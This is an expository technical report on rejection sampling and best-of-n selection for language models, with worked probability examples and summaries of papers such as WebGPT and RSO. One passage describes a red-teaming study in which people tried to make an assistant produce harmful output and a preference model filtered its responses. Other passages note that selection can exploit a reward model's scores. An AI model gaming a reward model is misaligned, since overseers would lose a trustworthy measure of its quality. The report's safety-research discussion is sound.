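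In many population genetics models, nobody can calculate the likelihood, but a computer can still simulate data. In *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* (1997), Tavaré, Balding and colleagues estimated how long ago a set of DNA sequences last shared an ancestor. They used computational methods because explicit formulas tended to be unavailable or unhelpful.

Suppose we draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate a data set with it, and keep the value only if the simulated data equal the real data. We then keep the value with probability equal to its likelihood, without calculating the likelihood. Von Neumann's blackjack procedure similarly accepts a path length x with probability e^(−x) without computing e^(−x).

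Exact matches are rare in large data sets, and with continuous data they have probability zero. ABC therefore keeps a parameter value if the distance between the simulated and real data is within a tolerance. Suppose a coin lands heads 9 times in 10 tosses, and every probability of heads is equally likely under our prior. We draw a probability from the prior, simulate 10 tosses, and keep the probability if the number of heads is close enough to 9.

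| Tolerance | Simulated heads that pass | Acceptance rate | Mean of kept values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 to 10 | 27% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 7 to 10 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4 to 10 | 64% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0 to 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The first row shows the exact posterior and the last shows the prior. In between, a looser tolerance keeps more draws but makes the answer less accurate.

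The tolerance test is a hard filter, which keeps every value that passes and rejects the rest. The kept values follow the prior conditional on passing, so the filter itself defines the target, and no acceptance probability is calculated from a target chosen beforehand. Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, proves that ABC gives "exact inference, but for the wrong model". With a tolerance of 1, for example, the kept coin probabilities follow the exact posterior for a model in which the recorded number of heads is equally likely to be correct, one too high or one too low.

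Scientists rarely believe that all errors up to the tolerance are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. Wilkinson therefore replaces the hard filter with random acceptance, where the probability depends on how likely an error of that size would be. He applies the idea to a model that dates the origin of primates from counts of fossil species. The earlier ABC analysis simulated an evolutionary tree and the fossils found from it, then compared the simulated counts with the real ones. Wilkinson simulates only the tree and uses the probability of the real counts given that tree as the acceptance probability. This gives exact draws from the posterior without a tolerance, although he expects it to be slow for many data sets.

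For large data sets, ABC usually compares a few summary statistics, such as averages, instead of the full data. If the summaries leave out relevant information, the filter may not distinguish between very different data sets. This extra approximation remains even when the tolerance shrinks to zero, and Wilkinson notes that its effect is generally unknown.

ABC thus avoids having to calculate the target, but it usually samples from a different distribution than the original target. It also still needs many simulations when the prior and posterior are very different. In *Mitonuclear incompatibility as a hidden driver behind the genome ancestry* (2022), a study of African cattle, geneticists compared four models of natural selection and ran 10 million simulations of each. They kept the 1% of simulations closest to the real data, and in a stricter version the closest 0.1%. Keeping a set percentage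 fixes the acceptance rate in advance and makes the tolerance depend on the simulations, so some are always accepted, even if none is close to the data.

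## Best-of-n takes the name of rejection sampling (from 2020)

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of its n completions even if all n are bad, so it always keeps something, like the fixed percentage in the cattle study. Researchers at OpenAI were already calling this rejection sampling in 2020, and researchers at Anthropic used the name for a close variant in 2022.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

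In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on hired labelers' comparisons of summaries, then improved the summarising model mainly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in a side experiment on how summary quality changes as one optimises harder for a given score. With best-of-n, one only has to raise n to optimise harder, whereas reinforcement learning needs a new training run for each level of optimisation. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model. In the caption of their graph,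 they call the procedure "best-of-N rejection sampling".

### WebGPT

The name "rejection sampling", which had earlier appeared in a caption, was included in a list of main methods in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). This paper also came from OpenAI and shared two authors with the summarisation paper. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a short description of the current page and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. One draw from this system therefore consists of a browsing session of up to 100 actions and the answer.

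Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. They trained the base model to imitate the demonstrations and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the base model. The other, "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

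With the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base model's answers 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the base model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures correspond to reward gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the base model's score by about 0.13 points, and doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.09. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

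Both methods used the same reward model, so Nakano and colleagues had to explain why selection did better than training. They offered four possible reasons:

- Many attempts at an answer may help simply because they use more computation.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 sessions the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found afterwards.
- The reward model's training data came mostly from the base model and from best-of-n, so its scores may hold up better under selection than under reinforcement learning.
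- Reinforcement learning has settings that need careful tuning, and best-of-n does not.

The researchers did not test these reasons separately. The extra computation alone makes the comparison uneven, because best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions per question while the reinforcement-learned model runs one. Carefully tuning the base model's training length and temperature also closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement-learned model.

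Applying best-of-n to the model trained with reinforcement learning gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods optimize against the same reward model, which either can exploit, and that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. Best-of-n depends on that variety, because drawing 64 answers doesn't help if they are all the same.

They also asked how best to use a fixed amount of computation per question, which allows many draws from a small model but only a few from a large one. The efficient combinations were 4 draws from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from the largest. Some selection was therefore worthwhile at every size, but past a certain n, using a larger model was more efficient.

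### Keeping two responses out of sixteen

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used selection as a safety measure in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people to try to make an AI assistant say harmful things. At each turn the assistant showed two responses, and the attacker marked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a reward model that here gave lower scores to more harmful responses.

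The version of the assistant labelled "rejection sampling" generated 16 responses at each turn, ranked them with the preference model, showed the attacker the two least harmful and rejected the other 14. The researchers did not try numbers other than 16.

The acceptance rate here is 2 in 16, regardless of the quality of the responses. Suppose that an attack makes the underlying model produce a harmful response half the time, and that the preference model ranks perfectly. At least two of the 16 responses will almost certainly be harmless, so the attacker sees a harmful one in about 0.03% of turns, compared with 75% if shown two unfiltered responses. If a stronger attack raises the share of harmful responses to 90%, the attacker sees at least one in 51% of turns. At that share, a filter that discarded every harmful response would keep drawing until it found two harmless ones, which would take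 20 draws on average.

Ganguli and colleagues compared this assistant with an unfiltered one, one prompted to behave well, and one trained by reinforcement learning, each at three sizes. The rejection-sampling assistant was the hardest to attack at every size, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. But they measured resistance to attack with a harmlessness score from a preference model, and picking responses by such a score will raise it even where the responses are no better.

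Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training and little afterwards. Selection needs no further training of the assistant, but it has to generate and score 16 responses at every turn, with a preference model running beside the language model.

The term "rejection sampling" still has no settled meaning. Lambert reserves it for the fine-tuning procedure but lists WebGPT among the works that use rejection sampling. He also says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n to put more computation into an answer.

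### Best-of-n beside the classical test

The four-completion example lets us compare random acceptance with best-of-4 at the same average number of draws. The target from the start of the report, proportional to base probability times reward, gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The largest ratio of target to base probability is 4, for D, so M is 4. Random acceptance therefore needs four draws per accepted sample on average. It accepts D every time, C two times in three, B one time in three, and A never.

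Suppose the four draws are B, A, C and B. Best-of-4 returns C. Random acceptance tests the candidates in order and may well accept the first B and stop, whatever the other draws are. Best-of-4 returns that B only if the other draws include no C or D.

Best-of-n also involves no randomness after the candidates are drawn and scored, unless two of them tie. Random acceptance needs a uniform random number for each candidate, which lets it keep B and C in the right proportions instead of always favouring C.

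If all four draws are A, which happens about 6% of the time, best-of-4 returns A. Random acceptance rejects all four and keeps drawing, and about 10% of its samples take more than eight draws. A company that serves answers to users may well prefer a fixed number of draws and a guaranteed answer.

Several researchers have objected to the shared name. An appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which "can be different", and then describes von Neumann's test with its bound M. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction and argue that keeping the best one or few of N samples trusts the reward model too much, because nothing keeps the choice close to the base model.

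They also describe top-k selection as the extreme case of statistical rejection sampling, in which only the highest reward is accepted. This fairly describes selection within one pool. Across many pools, however, the size of n still limits the output, and best-of-4 returns D less than a fifth of the time.

Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) show in *Uniform Race* that a sampler can use a fixed budget, pick the highest score and still approach a chosen target, so these two features alone don't explain the mismatch. Their method draws n candidates and weights them as importance resampling does. It then divides each weight by a fresh uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returns the candidate with the highest result.

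Dividing the weight w by the random number U gives a score that is at least M exactly when U is at most w/M, which is the classical condition for accepting a candidate under the bound M. Each candidate's score is therefore the largest M at which it would be accepted. A larger M makes the test stricter, so the method returns the candidate that would pass the strictest test, without needing M as an input.

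Shin and colleagues prove that if the weights have a maximum M, the method's probability for any event differs from the target's by at most (1 − 1/M)^n. No method that returns one of n draws can guarantee a smaller difference for every target with that maximum. In the neutron-collision example, where M is 1.8, the bound is 0.0003 for a pool of ten. The target probability of scattering is 60%. With the same pool, always picking the highest weight would return scattering 98% of the time, and importance resampling would return it 57% of the time.

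They also found an unexpected connection to Metropolis sampling. If a Metropolis sampler draws its starting state and every proposed state independently from the proposal distribution, then after n draws, including the starting state, its state has exactly the same distribution as the output of the uniform race.

So picking the highest-scoring sample from a fixed-size pool can approximate a chosen target distribution if the scores contain the right amount of randomness. Best-of-n adds no randomness to the scores, but we can still calculate the distribution of its output.

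### The distribution of the returned completion

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it from cumulative probabilities, assuming that no two completions have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower.

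The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)^n. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that best-of-n returns y:

P_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In the four-completion example, F is 0.50 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. For n = 4, the fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.4096, 0.8145 and 1. Subtracting each from the next gives the second row of this table:

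| n | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.566 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.560 | 2.53 | 1.702 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 2.96 | 2.795 | 3.175 |

Going from one draw to four raises the mean reward from 0.75 to 1.71. Going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.43, because with 16 draws the system already returns D, which has the maximum reward of 3, more than half the time. The rewards in this table are the reward model's scores. At large n, the true reward can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

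### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The last column of the table comes from a formula that many papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, have used as the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. For n = 4, the formula gives 0.636 nats, but the true value in the example is 0.566.

To see where the formula comes from, place every draw on a line from 0 to 1 according to its reward quantile u, which is the share of the base model's draws that score lower. For single draws, u is uniform. The highest of n draws lies below u with probability u^n, so its density is n × u^(n−1), as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, also write it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, taken over the selected draws:

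average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n−1) × (average of ln u).

For the highest of n uniform numbers, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives ln n − (n−1)/n.

This calculation treats every point on the line as a different completion, but in the example every point from 0.50 to 0.80 is the same completion, B. Selection tends to move the winning point towards the upper end of that range. The formula counts this as a change, even though the user receives B wherever in the range the point falls. The formula therefore overstates the change whenever single completions take up a lot of the line.

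Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. Even a system that always returned the better output would have a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit.

The formula is usually much more accurate for long texts. If no completion has a probability above δ, and no two completions tie, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 64 and no completion more likely than one in a million, this bound is about 0.008 nats.

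A reward that only marks answers right or wrong breaks the no-ties condition, however long the texts are. If the system breaks ties at random, selection changes the share of right answers but not how often each right answer appears relative to the others. A base model that is right half the time behaves like the coin. Selection can move one that is right a tenth of the time by at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the formula exceeds this limit well before n = 64.

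Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate of the divergence that a program can compute from the base model's probability for the returned completion. In the four-completion example with n = 4, the estimate averages 0.614, which removes about a third of the formula's excess over the true value of 0.566. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no counterexample.

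The same paper bounds the win rate of best-of-n against a single draw from the base model at n/(n+1). The opponent and the n candidates are n + 1 draws from the same model, so without ties each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). When both sides can return the same completion, they can tie, and counting each tie as half a win pulls the rate below the bound. In the example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 78%, and the bound is 80%. In the coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

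For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%, far above the 68% that WebGPT reached with human judges. The bound counts a win whenever the reward model scores an answer higher, even by a tiny margin. But human judges choose almost at random between answers of similar quality, and they sometimes prefer the one that the reward model scored lower.

### A rejection sampler with the same output

The density n × u^(n−1) also gives an exact link to the classical method. Suppose that no two draws tie, and take the best-of-n distribution as the target and the base model as the proposal. On the quantile line the proposal has density 1, so the ratio of target to proposal is n × u^(n−1). This is largest at u = 1, where it equals n, so M = n. The acceptance probability is the ratio divided by M:

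n × u^(n−1) / n = u^(n−1).

So a program could draw one completion at a time from the base model and accept it with probability u^(n−1). By von Neumann's proof, the accepted completions would follow the best-of-n distribution exactly. The acceptance rate would be 1/n, so each accepted completion would take n draws on average.

The acceptance probability, u^(n−1), is the chance that a completion at quantile u wins in best-of-n. Such a completion outscores one other draw with probability u, and to win it must outscore all n − 1 others.

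In the four-completion example, draws of the same completion tie. We can break the ties by giving each draw a random position within its completion's stretch of the line. Averaging u³ over each stretch then gives the chance of acceptance for n = 4:

| Completion | Range of u | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
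| B | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.289 | 0.087 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.101 | 0.405 |
| D | 0.95 to 1 | 0.927 | 0.046 | 0.185 |
| Sum | | | 0.250 | 1.000 |

The last column matches the best-of-4 row of the earlier table, and the program accepts a quarter of its draws.

This sampler is impractical for a real language model because u is unknown. A program could avoid calculating u by drawing n − 1 other outputs for each candidate and accepting the candidate only if it has the highest reward. But only one candidate in n would pass, so each sample would take n² draws on average. Best-of-n gets the same result from n draws, because it compares them all with each other and one of them must have the highest reward. It always takes exactly n draws, whereas the original sampler, even if u were known, would take a varying number with an average of n.

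A method that Nakano and colleagues used to predict best-of-n results rests on the same idea. Running best-of-64 many times to find its average quality would be wasteful, so they drew one larger pool of N answers and averaged over every possible subset of n. They did this without listing the subsets. With the answers sorted from worst to best, the answer in position i is the best of a random subset with probability

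C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one, and the worst wins none. In a large pool these probabilities become proportional to u^(n−1), with i/N in place of u. The researchers then averaged the scores that a separately trained reward model gave to the winners, since the scores used for selection would have flattered them.

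Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to a true rejection sampler that samples exactly from its own target. It automatically meets the classical conditions, because the target gives no probability to completions the base model can't produce, and the ratio of target to base probability never exceeds n. But in classical rejection sampling the user chooses a target and then looks for a bound M on this ratio, whereas in best-of-n the choice of n fixes both M and the target.

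The target depends only on how the rewards rank the completions, so, as Gui and colleagues note, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the output of best-of-n unchanged. They credit the underlying quantile mathematics to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. In the four-completion example, adding 10 to every reward greatly changed the distribution proportional to probability times reward, but it has no effect on best-of-n. Best-of-n therefore doesn't need rewards with a meaningful zero point, which makes it suitable for scores learned from comparisons.

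Best-of-n also doesn't use the gaps between scores, even though the comparisons determine them. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, best-of-4 would still return D 18.5% of the time. Under the target proportional to probability times reward, D's share would rise from 20% to 71%, and random acceptance would need about 14 draws per sample instead of 4.

For a given n, best-of-n also applies nearly the same selection pressure to every prompt with many distinct completions. At n = 64, about half of the returned completions come from the top 1% of the base model's draws, as Gui and colleagues point out. This happens whether the top 1% is far better than the rest or differs only by noise in the scores. The reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β), would respond to the size of the gaps in reward.

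## Defining the target by the reward and accepting at random (from 2022)

To use random acceptance, we need a target distribution that responds to the gaps between rewards but not to their zero point. The usual choice is the distribution that does best on the standard objective for reinforcement learning:

mean reward − β × KL divergence from the base model.

The setting β is the price, in points of reward, of moving one nat away from the base model. At β = 1, the four-completion example gives these values:

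| Distribution | Mean reward | KL divergence | Mean reward − KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Always D | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.713 | 0.566 | 1.147 |
| Reward-tilted | 1.763 | 0.531 | 1.232 |

Always returning D gives the maximum reward, but the divergence penalty cancels nearly all of it. The reward-tilted distribution in the last row has the highest possible value.

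### Why the tilted distribution is the best one

Write q(y) for the base model's probability of a completion y, and r(y) for its reward. The reward-tilted distribution is

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all completions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that it maximises the objective. Take any distribution s and write out its KL divergence from p:

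KL(s ‖ p) = KL(s ‖ q) − (mean reward under s)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

mean reward under s − β × KL(s ‖ q) = β ln Z − β × KL(s ‖ p).

The left side is the objective. On the right, β ln Z doesn't depend on s, and the KL divergence is zero when s equals p and positive otherwise. So only p maximises the objective, and every other distribution falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from p. In the example, ln Z is 1.232, and best-of-4 falls short by 0.085.

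The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call p the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that Todorov and Kappen found the same form in control theory in the 2000s. Metropolis and colleagues sampled from this distribution in 1953, with the negative of the energy in place of the reward and kT in place of β.

Adding 10 to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(10/β), which Z divides out, so rewards affect the distribution only through their differences. At β = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's odds between two outputs by the odds that a judge would prefer one to the other under the Bradley-Terry model. The base model writes A ten times as often as D, but a judge would prefer D to A by about 20 to 1, so D appears about twice as often as A in the tilted distribution.

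### The base model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider training without the KL penalty. A model that only maximises mean reward ends up writing the highest-scoring text every time. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the best distribution is a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For example, suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r/β) is that probability, and the posterior is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

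This view separates the choice of target from the method of sampling from it. Korbak and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to approximate the posterior, by adjusting a model's weights. Filtering the base model's outputs is another way. A system can therefore fail because its target doesn't capture what people want or because its outputs don't follow the target.

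*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same posterior for black-box agents, whose weights a developer can't change. Each draw is the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

The Bayesian view is little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the penalty as setting the strength of the evidence, with a stronger penalty meaning a smaller update. But a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't estimate the probability of any particular event. We can turn its scores into a likelihood by subtracting the highest possible score and taking exponentials, but this works for any β, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which β is right.

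### The acceptance test

To sample from the tilted distribution, we use the base model as the proposal. The ratio of target to proposal is

p(y)/q(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The base model's probability has cancelled. The ratio is largest for the completion with the highest reward, r_max, so M = exp(r_max/β)/Z. Dividing the ratio by M also removes Z, and the chance of accepting y is

exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).

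This is Smith and Gelfand's rule for sampling a posterior, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The program needs only the text of each completion, its reward and a random number, so it can use a commercial model that returns text without probabilities.

For the four completions at β = 1, the test gives:

| Completion | Base probability | Reward | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted draws |
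|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.055 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.293 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 0.171 | 1.000 |

The acceptance rate is 0.171, so each accepted sample takes 5.9 draws on average. The tilted distribution therefore needs more draws than best-of-4 to get its higher reward at a lower KL divergence. With six draws, best-of-n would reach a mean reward of 1.99, at a divergence of 0.88 nats. Best-of-n gets more reward per draw here than the tilted distribution, but less for a given divergence.

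Lowering β raises the reward, the divergence and the cost:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average draws | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 2.8 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 5.9 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 13.0 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 18.9 | 2.94 | 2.72 |

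As β approaches zero, the program keeps drawing until it gets D, which takes 20 draws on average. Real text can require far more draws, because the best possible completion may be extremely rare. If most completions score 10 points below it, then at β = 1 the program accepts only about one in 22,000 of them.

The number of completions the program has to draw also depends on the prompt. If a prompt's completions all score within 0.1 of each other, the program keeps at least 90% of its draws at β = 1, because there is little to gain by choosing between them. Best-of-64 would still draw 64 completions.

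### When the highest reward is unknown

The test needs r_max, the highest reward of any completion that the base model can write for the prompt. If a program estimates r_max from 20 trial draws, there is a 36% chance that D isn't among them. If the best completion it finds is C, the program sets r_max to 2 and accepts every C and every D. The shares become 0.179, 0.292, 0.397 and 0.132, so D appears less than half as often as it should. The average number of draws per accepted completion falls to 2.6.

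If the guess for r_max is too high, the accepted samples still follow the target distribution, but getting them takes more draws. At β = 1, each extra point multiplies the average number of draws by e, so setting r_max to 5 instead of 3 raises it from 5.9 to 43. If the reward has a fixed maximum, as a score between 0 and 1 does, the program can use that as r_max.

Otherwise, we can choose a bound M that our compute allows and measure the resulting error. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, call this quasi-rejection sampling. They published the final version as *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (2022). The program runs the ordinary test with this M, so its output follows a clipped version of the target, as in the collision example with M too low.

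Eikema and colleagues added a way to measure the error. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that this distance is at most the probability of drawing an outcome from the target whose ratio exceeds M. In the example with r_max set to 2, only D's ratio exceeds the bound, so the distance is at most 0.293. The actual distance is 0.161.

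A program can estimate the error and the acceptance rate for many values of M from a single batch of draws, by weighting each draw by its ratio of target to proposal. The user can then choose a trade-off between accuracy and computation. We can't make a comparable estimate for Metropolis sampling, because we usually can't calculate the probability that it returns a given text. However, like the trial run, the estimate leaves out any outcome that doesn't appear in the batch. If the batch contains no D, the estimated error at r_max = 2 is zero. Eikema and colleagues used batches of a million draws, which makes it less likely that they missed an important outcome but doesn't rule it out.

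In one experiment, the goal was to generate only biographies of scientists, half of them women. The base model was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 1.8% of the texts it generated were about scientists, and 7.5% were about women. The target had the same exponential form as the tilted distribution, with weights for these two features in place of a reward.

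The proposal was a model already trained to approximate the target. It wrote about scientists 69% of the time and about women 27% of the time. Keeping one draw in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, with an estimated distance of 0.27 from the target. Keeping one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%. Because the proposal is a different model from the base model, the base model's probabilities no longer cancel, and the program has to calculate the probability of each text under both.

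### Choosing training pairs with the test

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), Liu and colleagues used random acceptance to choose training data. Their method, RSO, trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. A similar method, direct preference optimization (DPO), often uses pairs from human comparisons of other models' outputs. Liu and colleagues argued that the pairs should come from the tilted distribution, since that is what the model is supposed to learn.

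They approximated it with a finite pool:

1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt from the starting model, and score them.
2. Set r_max to the highest score among the responses not yet accepted.
3. Go through these responses and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β).
4. Remove the accepted responses from the pool. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted responses.
5. Group the eight into pairs, and have the reward model mark the better one in each.

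The highest-scoring response left in the pool always passes the test, so the method can't get stuck. With a very large β, every response passes, and the eight kept are ordinary draws from the starting model. As β approaches zero, only the top remaining response passes each time, so the method keeps the eight highest-scoring responses.

Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses follow the tilted distribution as the pool grows without limit. With 64 responses, the highest score in the pool may be well below the true r_max, which would make the test too lenient. The method also never accepts the same response twice. This hardly matters for long texts, but in the four-completion example, a request for four samples would return A, B, C and D once each, whatever their rewards.

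The experiments used Google's T5 models, with 770 million parameters for the model in training and 11 billion for the reward model. Another Google model, PaLM 2-L, compared the outputs with reference texts. Human raters also chose the best of three outputs, one from each way of making the pairs:

| Source of the pairs | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: raters' choice | Dialogue: win rate | Dialogue: raters' choice |
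|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Starting model, no selection | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Starting model, random acceptance | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

In dialogue, most of the gain in win rate came from using the starting model's own responses with the reward model's labels. Random acceptance added only 1.4 points, though the raters saw a larger benefit. More data doesn't explain the benefit, at least for summaries, where training on all 64 responses without selection gave a win rate of 68.8%. Of the β values tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best, so some randomness beat keeping the top eight. However, the same reward model both selected the responses and scored this comparison.

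Later researchers have approached the problem of the unknown maximum differently. Soft best-of-n draws a fixed pool and picks one completion with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so it doesn't need r_max at all. This is importance resampling with the tilted distribution as the target. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) cites a bound on the KL divergence between its output and the target:

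ln(1 + V/(n × m²)),

where m and V are the mean and variance of exp(r/β) over the base model's draws. In the four-completion example at β = 1, the bound is 0.34 nats for a pool of 4 and 0.03 for a pool of 64.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead chose a target with a known bound. They wanted to select model outputs, such as drafts of clinical notes, for experts to label, with rare outputs appearing more often than in ordinary draws. Their target multiplies each output's probability by a weight between 1 and a maximum W that they set in advance, and rarer outputs get larger weights. Accepting each draw with probability weight/W samples the target exactly. When W is so large that nearly every draw is rejected, they suggest fine-tuning a model towards the target instead.

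### Hard filters

A hard filter requires neither r_max nor a random number. If a fraction a of the base model's completions pass, the target can be defined as the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. This divides the probability of each passing completion by a and sets the rest to zero. The ratio of target to proposal is then 1/a for every passing completion, so M = 1/a, and the acceptance probability is 1 for completions that pass and 0 for those that fail. The value of a doesn't have to be computed. Discarding the failures is therefore exact rejection sampling in von Neumann's sense.

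If the filter accepts a fraction a of completions, each one it keeps becomes 1/a times as probable, so the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/a). Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that no other distribution whose completions all pass the filter is closer to the base model by this measure. The filter also preserves the relative odds of the completions that pass. In their example, if a model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences pass, the ratio stays at 100.

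When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the acceptance test keeps every pass and keeps a failure with probability exp(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 0.25. Dymetman proves that with this reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered base model as β goes to zero. Without the KL penalty, a model that always wrote the same correct answer would be just as good as one that kept the full variety of correct answers, because both would get a reward of 1.

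Blocking forbidden words during generation gives a different result from filtering finished completions. Suppose B is the only completion that contains a forbidden word. The filter removes B and rescales the rest, giving A, C and D probabilities of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. If the program blocks the forbidden word after the model has written "Yes", all of B's probability goes to C and D, the other completions that start with "Yes", and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.13. To match the filter, the program would have to make "Yes" less likely, because some of its continuations are forbidden.

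Kim and colleagues prove that no practical next-token model can match the filtered distribution in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof uses a base model that writes a hard problem followed by a possible solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A next-token model that matched the filtered distribution would have to compute whether the problem has a solution before writing one.

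Filtering can require many samples for each one accepted. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Google's Gemma-2B and kept only those containing "amazing", 0.23% passed, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.1 nats between the filtered distribution and the model's own. They therefore trained a second model to approximate the filtered distribution and filtered its output instead, which raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%. In another test, where stories with a sad opening needed a happy ending, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

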